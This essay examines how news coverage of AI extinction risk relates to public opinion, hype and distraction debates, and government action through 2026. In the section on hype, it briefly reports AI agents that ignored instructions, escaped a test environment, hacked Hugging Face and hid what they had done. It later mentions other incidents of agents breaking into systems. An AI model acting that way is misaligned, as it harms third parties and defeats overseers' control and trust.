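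That split is hard to explain if more coverage simply produces more worry. Between 2022 and 2024, right-leaning American outlets were, if anything, more likely than left-leaning ones to stress extinction and loss of control, yet conservatives' concern didn't grow. People may be influenced more by politicians they trust than by the number of articles they see. President Trump called the fears a "hoax" in September, though liberals and conservatives may have started to diverge long before that.

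### Other things that change people's minds

Even a perfect correlation between coverage and worry wouldn't show that news causes worry. Editors may publish more warnings because readers are already anxious, or editors and readers may both be reacting to more capable AI systems. More people can also judge AI from their own experience. In YouGov's polls, the share using AI at least weekly rose from 28 percent in March 2025 to 37 percent in April 2026.

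Frequent AI users seem to worry more about extinction. In April 2023, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about it, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. If that gap still held, and the extra 9 percent of Americans using AI weekly had all previously been non-users, the change would have raised national concern by about 2.3 points (0.09 × 26). Concern actually rose by 8 points, so growing use could explain some of the rise but, even on these generous assumptions, not most of it.

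Using AI may not explain the gap between users and non-users. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults, and in 2023 they were twice as likely as people over 65 to worry that it would end humanity (60 percent versus 30 percent). AI use also grew during 2024, while worry fell.

Frequent users are also more hopeful about AI's effects. In March 2025, 56 percent of weekly users expected it to be good for society, compared with 19 percent of everyone else. But a person can find a chatbot very helpful and still suspect that more advanced systems might kill everyone.

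Worry about jobs may also explain some of the concern. Pew found that concern among adults under 30 kept rising after 2023, from 42 to 55 percent in 2026, while among people over 65 it went from 61 to 59 percent. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of young adults expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent. Young people looking for a first job have a reason to worry about AI that pensioners don't, although the two groups also get their news from different places.

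### What experiments can add

An experiment can separate the effect of news from other influences. Researchers choose at random who reads a warning, so readers and non-readers should otherwise be alike. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60 percent relied on surveys, and 12.4 percent, or about 31, used survey experiments.

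YouGov's second poll in April 2023 contained a small experiment of this kind. It divided the 1,000 respondents at random into three groups and asked each whether it supported a six-month pause on some AI development:

| What people read first | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 22% |
| Over 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing profound risks | 61% | 19% |
| The same, plus critics who said the letter overstated the risks | 60% | 20% |

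With about 333 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of seven points. The true effect of reading about the letter could therefore range from a small drop in support to a rise of about 11 points. Many respondents had probably already heard about the letter, which would make the groups more alike. The pollsters asked for answers right away, so the experiment can't show whether any effect lasted.

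In larger experiments at the University of Zurich, headlines about AI catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe, though the researchers mainly wanted to know whether such warnings distract people from present harms. To test how long an effect lasts, researchers could send half of a random sample a daily AI warning for two weeks, then ask everyone the same questions the next day, a month later and three months later. If the two halves differed at first but not at the end, the effect would have worn off.

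The best available clues about how long public worry lasts come from ordinary polls, and they conflict. American drivers' fear of self-driving cars had barely faded ten months after the crashes of March 2018. Concern about extinction from AI fell ten points in the twenty months after April 2023, but that decline could have had several causes.

### Worried, but about other things first

Worry about AI doesn't necessarily affect how people vote. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues.

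Few voters belong to both groups. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. About 2 percent did both. Among voters who expected AI to end humanity, roughly one in 14 ranked it as a top issue, only slightly more than the one in 18 among other voters.

"Don't care" is a little unfair to these voters, since they could choose only two issues and some may doubt that any politician could do much about AI. But it is hard to believe that a quarter of the electorate expects extinction the way people expect a bill to arrive. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical until voters see its effects in their own lives.

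The gap matters to politicians because they can defy a majority with little risk if few voters will punish them for it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. If we loosely combine the two polls, about 860 of every 1,000 constituents would favour the standards, but only 60 would put AI near the top of their list, and some of those 60 might care about it because they want faster progress. AI companies care a great deal about how senators vote. But a senator who wants to support the standards would offend very few constituents.

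Low salience can change quickly. Jain compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 became clear only after the Supreme Court did it. Yank-Jacobs feared that it would take a crisis to make AI salient to voters.

The September alarm was an unusually good opportunity to test agenda-setting, though it was not a crisis of that kind. If Bernard Cohen was right that the press mainly influences what people think about, weeks of coverage should have changed AI's rank among voters' priorities more than it changed how many people were worried. Voters answered The Argument's poll three months before Coxon resigned. Repeating the question word for word would show whether that 6 percent had grown, and a third poll a few months later would show whether any increase had lasted.

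## Does alarm about AI add to the hype or distract from present harms?

When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligent AI in early September 2026, some people dismissed the fears behind it as another form of industry hype, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Critics also complain that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Others say exaggerated warnings provoke a backlash, or that people eventually stop listening. Any of these complaints could apply to a correct warning, so none of them settles how dangerous AI is.

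### Does danger sell AI?

Lee Vinsel, who studies the social side of science and technology, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper about AI products that can't do what their sellers promise, gives his definition as criticism that "both needs and feeds" the hype about the technology it attacks.

The paper's example is emotion recognition, software that supposedly reads people's feelings from their faces. In 2021 Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to identify dissidents with great accuracy. A law based on that fear might ban the software at protests but let employers keep using it to judge job applicants, and its makers could cite the law as proof that it works. A critic who believes the makers' claims can therefore end up asking for the wrong law.

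The linguist Emily Bender made a similar charge against AI safety as a whole in *“AI safety” is AI hype* (2024). She had parodied an open letter about building AI for a better future, which she attributed to "the 'AI Safety' crowd". OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the signatories, and people who worked on AI safety objected that they were very different from them. Bender replied that the rhetoric of AI's "doomers" and "boosters" was "nearly indistinguishable", because both draw attention to the technology and away from the people who build it, sell it or suffer from it.

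Much of her evidence was an article in *TIME* about a report commissioned by the US government, which warned of an "extinction-level threat". She had fair complaints about the journalism. The magazine didn't say who wrote the report until the ninth paragraph. The only dissenter it quoted doubted that the government would follow the recommendations, and nobody in the article questioned the danger.

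Bender's technical argument has held up poorly. She wrote that fear of AI-assisted weapons required "an imaginative leap" and that fear of losing control rested on a belief that language models would "combust into consciousness". But a program can do harm without being conscious. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, an article for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, Phillips (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents, despite explicit instructions to stay off the web, escaped a test environment that summer, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. This was far less serious than human extinction, but warning that AI agents can escape their developers' control no longer requires exaggeration.

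Bender was still unconvinced in May 2026, when she and the sociologist Alex Hanna devoted a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to what its description calls Sanders's "descent into doomerism".

In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) define AI hype as speculative, industry-led stories that present AI as transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary. They set aside whether the claims are accurate and object to hype because it helps concentrate money and power in AI companies, spreads their products quickly and leaves the public little say.

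Some warnings of extinction fit that description, but others contradict it. An executive who says that superintelligence is coming, and that responsible people must therefore build it first, is calling AI transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary, and is asking for more money. Sanders agrees that it would be transformative, but he wants to ban anyone from building it. Calling both positions "doomerism" hides this disagreement.

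### Telling a warning from a sales pitch

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, accuses AI companies of using fear deliberately. He contrasts them with the American cigarette makers who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer unwelcome science by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about future catastrophes, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it. He points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and that none observed it.

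That is a good reason to distrust the executives, but it doesn't show what they believed. Kayser-Bril himself thinks they more likely noticed how well the message worked than planned it at a secret meeting. A company might also keep building something it feared because it expected its rivals to carry on, which would be reckless and perhaps self-serving, but not a marketing trick.

There are several replies to the marketing charge. Phillips notes that many of the people calling for precautions are academics, regulators or whistleblowers. One of them is Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about the risk to banks' systems. Many of the warnings also came before the products. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared eight years before ChatGPT. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports that Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years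 before one of the early accusations that his warnings were self-interested, and concludes that the accusation "falls flat". That's too generous to Musk, who could have been sincere when he made the donation and still have found the warnings useful once he had an AI company.

The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* quotes OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement, which said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society if people built or used it incorrectly. The announcement can support either side of the debate over whether such warnings are hype, because it came years before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell but also made the new organisation sound important.

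Better evidence would come from things that are costly to fake:

- **Private messages.** Executives who used fear as a tactic would probably be calmer among themselves than in public. Court cases and leaks could show whether they were.
- **The rules they accept.** A company that warned of extinction but fought every binding rule would look insincere. Supporting a rule that delayed its own next product would count in its favour, unless the rule hurt smaller rivals more.
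- **What the speaker gives up.** Resignations such as Geoffrey Hinton's and Jacob Coxon's are good evidence of sincerity, though sincere people can be wrong.
- **What staff may say.** In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's agreements restricted employees from telling the authorities about safety risks. A company that thought danger was good advertising would have had less reason to do that.

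Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that warnings about AI increase investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. One could check whether orders and share prices rise in the days after a prominent warning, as they often do after a successful launch. Technology shares fell two months after Coxon's resignation, which at least doesn't suggest that fear reliably attracts investors.

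Even if warnings did raise sales, they could be true. Smoke alarm makers profit when people worry about fires, but house fires still happen. Phillips makes this point about AI, arguing that suspicion of the speaker's motives can't replace examining the evidence.

### Three experiments with headlines

Before ChatGPT, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence, while important, might draw attention from more pressing issues. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, took up the complaint: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Some scholars call such fears "wishful worries", problems that would be nice to have compared with the ones people already face. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses the phrase to argue that imagined threats overshadow urgent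 ones.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim on readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Nobody took part twice.

They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

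The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would have p-values below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The last column therefore gives p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
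|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
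| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. Most ratings of immediate harm also rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. The exception was a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It didn't recur in the third experiment, which had more people and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. The drop was probably a fluke, although a small distracting effect remains possible.

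People also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is hard to understand if they were picturing everyone on Earth dying.

A more basic limitation is that the ratings don't make people choose between dangers. Someone can rate every danger on the list 9 out of 10, but distraction involves competition for limited resources. For example, an editor with only one reporter free has to choose between a story about extinction and one about a biased hiring program. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments are evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals but leave open how institutions set agendas, fund work and direct regulators' attention.

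### Newsrooms, parliaments and funders

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into steps. Its supporters say that talk of extinction increases investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and leads companies to talk about the future and politicians to legislate for it. For each step, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take anything away from efforts to address present harms. They find little evidence for most of the steps, but accept that there may be trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased and abusive text out of training data might be a priority for someone worried about current harms but useless against a takeover by AI. They rely heavily on a few American examples, and one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

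People who doubt that alarm about AI distracts from present harms rely on Erich Grunewald, who looked for signs of distraction in 2023, after that spring's open letters about AI risk. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as extreme risks. Google searches for AI ethics and its best-known advocates held steady or grew, with copyright a possible exception, and several of those advocates gained Twitter followers faster than before. Funders didn't abandon the advocates either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year.

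Search interest and follower counts are weaker evidence than funding. Some of the advocates were in the news that spring for arguing against the extinction warnings, so the dispute may have made them better known without drawing more attention to biased software. All of this evidence comes from 2023, and foundations can take longer than a few months to change their priorities.

Newspapers don't seem to have replaced stories about AI's present harms with stories about extinction, which remained a small part of their coverage of AI's harms even during the ChatGPT boom. But article counts can't show whether newspapers would have run even more stories about present harms without the warnings about extinction.

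The extra attention may also come from topics other than AI. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 20 days a year on technology, four of them on AI, all on present harms. After a wave of alarm, it spends ten days on AI, three on extinction and seven on present harms. The share of AI time given to present harms has fallen from 100 to 70 percent, but they get three more days. The committee has taken the six extra days from another topic, perhaps rural broadband.

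Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, argue that speculation in this field hinders the regulation of present harms. They mention that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in 2023, and that the prominent safety researcher Yoshua Bengio later chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for AI. These events show that concern about existential risk influenced officials, but not that officials neglected other problems as a result. The researchers examined the papers' assumptions about AI and didn't measure how officials spent their time.

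*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated, though it did not rule out catastrophe, and said these fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material.

The most worrying example for people who study bias is Britain's AI Security Institute, which stopped focusing on bias when ministers renamed the institute in 2025. Alarm about extinction may have contributed, but the government was also turning towards national security and economic growth. The institute also kept working on cybercrime, which is a present harm too.

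Nobody appears to have counted how many hours legislators spend on each kind of harm, or how many staff regulators assign to it. A researcher could estimate legislators' time from transcripts of parliamentary hearings, sorting each AI session by subject and comparing the years before and after 2023. If time on present harms fell while time on extinction rose, and the same didn't happen in countries where warnings about extinction got less coverage, the case that these warnings are a distraction would be much stronger.

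### Did the alarm of 2023 backfire?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and fierce critic of what she calls "AI panic", thinks the warnings eventually backfired. In Techdirt's *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone, Leading To A Backlash*, she argues that they built support for strict laws by frightening people, and that those who listened later regretted it. She had written a year earlier that this might happen.

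Weiss-Blatt's two main cases are the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed. Gabriele Mazzini, the AI Act's lead author, said that "the regulatory bar maybe has been set too high". Academics and start-up founders united against SB 1047. Weiss-Blatt expected the incoming Trump administration to be less receptive to warnings about AI.

The order of events fits Weiss-Blatt's argument, but laws that cost companies money attract opposition even when nobody has mentioned extinction. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the warnings about extinction, so those warnings can explain only part of what Mazzini regretted. Weiss-Blatt says campaigners got general-purpose systems added to the Act.

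Weiss-Blatt thinks the alarm made the AI Act too strict. Kayser-Bril gives nearly the opposite account, in which talk of extinction helped the industry and von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the Act within months of repeating the extinction warning. The alarm could have added some rules and weakened others, but neither writer shows what the law would have looked like without it.

The public shows little sign of a lasting backlash. Americans' concern about extinction dipped in 2024, which would fit Weiss-Blatt's account, but the dip had reversed by spring 2026, and that September a large majority wanted safety standards for AI companies. If the warnings of 2023 permanently turned anyone against regulation, it was more likely politicians and people in the industry than ordinary voters.

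### Crying wolf

A related fear is that people will ignore a correct warning because earlier ones came to nothing. Phillips lists predictions of doom that people remember with embarrassment, including overpopulation, runaway nanotechnology and black holes from the Large Hadron Collider. He also includes the Y2K computer bug, which is a poor example of a false alarm. Warnings can look foolish afterwards because people acted on them, and programmers spent years fixing the faulty software.

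Weiss-Blatt's best evidence that AI warnings have lost credibility comes from proposals to limit computing power. By her account, the Center for AI Safety once proposed banning openly released models trained with more than 10²³ operations. Meta's Llama 2 exceeded that limit, and no catastrophe followed. She says such proposals claimed that crossing their thresholds would bring doom. But a threshold can be a precaution, set without predicting that every model above it will cause a disaster. Even so, a limit that turns out to be far too low does make people doubt whoever set it.

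When years pass without an AI catastrophe, some forecasts should lose much more credibility than others. Someone might give equal odds to two views: that AI has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity within ten years, and that it has no chance of doing so. If the danger is spread evenly over the decade, the first view implies a 0.9^0.3, or 96.9 percent, chance that humanity survives the first three years. After three years without catastrophe, the person's confidence in that view should fall only from 50 percent to 0.969 / (0.969 + 1), or 49.2 percent. If the first view had instead predicted a 90 percent chance of catastrophe within those three years, confidence in it should fall from 50 percent to about 9 percent over the same period.

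People don't necessarily do this arithmetic. The best evidence of how they react to false alarms probably comes from weather warnings, but the findings conflict. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false alarms. Ten years later, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed residents of the south-eastern United States and found that a county's false alarm rate didn't predict whether people took shelter.

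Neither result applies easily to AI. People who hear a tornado siren know within the hour whether the tornado came, and over the years some warnings prove right, which restores trust. No one would survive to confirm a correct warning of extinction. Smaller incidents, such as the hacking of Hugging Face, are the closest equivalent to a tornado hitting the next county, and they can show that part of a warning was right but not that the worst part is.

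So far the public doesn't seem to have grown tired of warnings about AI. Coxon's post reached more people than any of the earlier resignations, after more than three years of similar warnings. Still, a campaigner who wrongly predicts a catastrophe in a particular year will be easier to dismiss next time, and colleagues who never named a year may be too.

The best supported of these complaints is the charge of criti-hype against critics who repeat claims about products that don't work, such as emotion recognition. The charge is much weaker against warnings about abilities that AI systems have since demonstrated, and nobody has shown that these warnings are mainly a way to sell AI. Readers don't appear to forget present harms when they read about extinction. Regulators with small budgets might neglect those harms, and the British institute's change of remit is a good reason to check whether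 they do.

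## Do governments act on AI safety when coverage peaks?

Governments responded to both big waves of alarm about AI, in 2023 and in September 2026, mostly with hearings, summits and voluntary pledges. The American state laws that set binding safety rules for AI developers came between the two waves. This pattern is based on only about fifteen events, but political scientists have a theory that would predict it and have tested part of that theory on Congress.

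### Policy windows

Every government has more problems than it has time for. Signé (2026) starts from this shortage of time in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* and asks why some problems reach the agenda, and why governments never adopt some of the policies that reach it.

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known answer in 1984. He described three separate streams. In the problem stream, people notice that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and the public mood. A "policy window" opens when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal is ready, and those in power want to act, but most windows close before anything passes.

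News coverage can draw attention to AI safety, but it can't produce a finished bill or a majority willing to pass it. Suppose a safety bill takes two years to draft and a wave of alarm lasts two months. A legislator who starts drafting on the first day of the alarm will finish 22 months after it ends. One who started two years earlier can introduce the bill during the alarm.

A law can look like a quick response to scrutiny even when the bill came first, as with California's rules for companion chatbots. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, lists a burst of scrutiny in August 2025 after lawsuits over a teenager's suicide. California enacted the rules seven weeks later, on 13 October, but the state senate had had the bill since January.

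### Does Congress follow the front page?

Walgrave and colleagues tested whether media storms, which are sudden and lasting surges in coverage, change what Congress discusses. They sorted front-page *New York Times* stories and 15,435 congressional hearings from 1996 to 2006 into the same policy topics and kept the 16 domestic ones. They then calculated each topic's monthly share of the stories and of the hearings.

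A hearing takes a few weeks to arrange, so the researchers matched each month's hearings with average coverage over the previous three months. They also allowed for earlier hearings on the same topic and for what Americans had told Gallup pollsters was the country's most important problem.

Coverage did predict hearings. When a topic's share of the front page rose by ten percentage points, its share of congressional hearings tended to rise by about 2.6 points in ordinary times, and by about 3.9 points if there had been a media storm on the topic in one of the three months. Congress held roughly 117 hearings a month, so these increases amount to about three extra hearings a month in ordinary times and four or five after a storm.

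Walgrave and colleagues conclude that Congress goes into "overdrive" during a media storm. Their coefficients support a weaker claim, because hearings rise faster with coverage during storms but start from a baseline 2.4 points lower. A topic with one recent storm gets more hearings than an equally covered topic without one only if it averages more than about 18 percent of the front page over three months. At 20 percent, the storm adds about 0.3 points, or one hearing every three months. Repeated storms add much more. A topic with storms in all three months and 30 percent of the front page would get five or six more hearings a month than an equally covered topic without storms.

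For most topics, hearings depend more on the amount of coverage than on whether it came in a sudden surge, so steady, heavy coverage of AI should lead to hearings too.

The model explained only about 5 percent of the month-to-month variation in hearings within topics. When the researchers analysed months with and without storms separately, the difference between them was only marginally significant. News and hearings also influenced each other, though news had the stronger effect.

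Voters' views on the most important problem had no detectable effect on the next month's congressional hearings. If that still holds, Congress could hold many hearings on AI even though only 6 percent of voters put it among their top two issues in mid-2026.

Hearings are among the easiest things for a legislature to do. To hold one, a member needs a willing committee chair and a week's public notice. Walgrave and colleagues suspected that laws and budgets would respond to news in even sharper bursts, but they didn't test this, and earlier research gives some reason to doubt it.

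*The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) reviewed 19 studies of whether news affects politicians' priorities. Twelve found strong or considerable influence, and seven found little or none. All the researchers who found strong influence measured what the review calls "symbolic" agendas, such as presidential speeches. Researchers who looked at legislation or spending found much less influence.

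According to the review, coverage also seems to influence politicians more when the issue is new, the news is bad, the stories point to a clear solution, or one institution is plainly responsible. AI's dangers are new to most politicians, and the news about them is bad. But the warnings are heavily hedged, experts disagree about the remedy, and responsibility is spread over US federal agencies, the fifty states and many other countries. These findings suggest that coverage of AI's dangers would lead to a lot of discussion but less legislation.

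### When officials make the news

Kingdon thought the press mattered little. According to the study guide SuperSummary, the media came up as important in only 26 percent of his interviews with people who worked on federal policy. Walgrave and Van Aelst quote his explanation: "The media report what is going on in government, by and large." They also cite a 1977 study of three safety laws in the US Senate, which found that *New York Times* coverage had followed the legislation rather than led it.

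In *Who Influences Whom?*, Edwards and Wood (1999) tracked the attention that presidents, Congress and the press gave to five issues, including crime and health care. Presidents mostly reacted to the news and to world events. On domestic policy the influence was more mutual, and a president could sometimes draw the attention of Congress and the press to a favoured initiative.

Government action sometimes comes before AI coverage. Some of the biggest peaks in Shen's *Wall Street Journal* data followed government announcements. On 30 September 2026, ABC and CBS covered AI's dangers in their reports on a White House summit. Those reports came after the summit, so they should not be counted as pressure to hold it.

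Comparing government action with coverage from the preceding weeks, as the hearings study did, only partly solves this problem, because governments announce summits months ahead and reporters write about the preparations.

### The peak of 2023

The first government responses in 2023 came quickly. On 16 May, eight weeks after the open letter calling for a pause in AI training, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. Two weeks later, executives and scientists signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. On 7 June, eight days after the statement, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety. On 21 July, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House.

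President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October, five months after the statement. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. On 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park and signed a declaration on AI's risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the same time.

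Only Biden's executive order put legal duties on AI developers. He could issue it without a vote in Congress, which passed no AI safety law that year.

This evidence fits the idea that heavy coverage produces fast action that requires little of governments. But ministers were also reacting to ChatGPT itself, which they could try on their own phones. Nobody has published monthly counts of coverage for the whole year, and the best study of coverage after ChatGPT's release stops on 31 May, so we can't tell whether the order and the summit came at the height of alarmed coverage or well after it.

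### The quieter years

Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote in a Techdirt recap of 2024 that AI panic "reached a peak and then fell down" that year. Polls partly support this, since Americans' concern about extinction reached its lowest recorded level at the end of 2024. But the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI and risk was much higher in 2025 than before ChatGPT. Discussion of extinction may have declined over those two years, even though discussion of AI did not.

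Governments acted on AI throughout this period. The European Parliament passed the AI Act on 13 March 2024, nearly three years after the European Commission had proposed it. In May, 16 companies made new safety pledges at a summit in Seoul, which the organisers had planned at the Bletchley summit. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), eight countries and the European Union pledged at Seoul to set up further safety institutes.

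In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a much stricter bill. It would have made developers test the most powerful models before release and let the state's attorney general sue them over harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that its standards were excessive.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which required large developers to publish their safety protocols, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. He signed it seven weeks after the disappointing launch of GPT-5, when much of the press was asking whether AI was a bubble. If coverage had decided the matter, Newsom would probably have been more willing to regulate in 2024, a year after the extinction statement, than in the slump of 2025.

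The proposal had changed more than the mood had. Newsom had commissioned a report from experts, which appeared in June 2025. It warned of "irreversible harms" and recommended transparency rules and whistleblower protections. SB 53 followed that advice and dropped the parts of SB 1047 that companies had fought hardest. In Kingdon's terms, the work that made the law possible happened in the policy stream, after the alarm of 2023 had passed.

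Meanwhile, President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and less than 15 months after it was issued. The Republican platform had promised this the previous summer. Three weeks later, at a summit in Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries supported. The meeting was called the "AI Action Summit", a change from the "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

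In December 2025, after White House advisers had dismissed warnings about AI for months, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act later that month anyway. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers of frontier AI with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

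Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The governor signed it about two months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Illinois legislators normally finish their spring session at the end of May, so they had probably voted on the bill before most of that summer's incidents of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems.

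### Autumn 2026

Within days of Coxon's post on 8 September, Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was bringing senators together the following week for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that month, but it hasn't become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

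On 29 September, three weeks after the post, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

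Trump had called the fears about AI a "hoax" less than two weeks before he signed the accord. He may have wanted to be seen doing something while AI's dangers were on the evening news, or his staff may have been negotiating it since the summer. Coverage can explain the timing only if the negotiations began or sped up after 8 September.

Members of Congress have also put forward three broader proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they go:

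- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to other people. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

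None of the bills had become law by 4 December. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, as the self-driving car bills did in 2018. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, months after the September alarm.

The table sets the main events against the coverage record. Where nobody has published a count for the month, it gives the general mood.

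| Event | Date | Coverage at the time | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing with Sam Altman | 16 May 2023 | ChatGPT boom | No |
| Seven companies' pledges at the White House | 21 July 2023 | Boom year, no monthly count | No |
| Biden's executive order | 30 October 2023 | Boom year, no monthly count | Yes, until January 2025 |
| Bletchley summit and first safety institutes | 1–2 November 2023 | Boom year, no monthly count | No |
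| European Parliament passes the AI Act | 13 March 2024 | Less alarm about extinction | Yes, in stages |
| Seoul summit pledges | May 2024 | Less alarm about extinction | No |
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | 29 September 2024 | Less alarm about extinction | It would have |
| Trump revokes Biden's order | 20 January 2025 | Less alarm about extinction | Removes duties |
| Paris summit | February 2025 | Less alarm about extinction | No |
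| Newsom signs SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | Disappointment after GPT-5 | Yes, from January 2026 |
| Hochul signs the RAISE Act | December 2025 | Disappointment after GPT-5 | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Illinois enacts SB 315 | July 2026 | Before the September alarm | Yes, from January 2027 |
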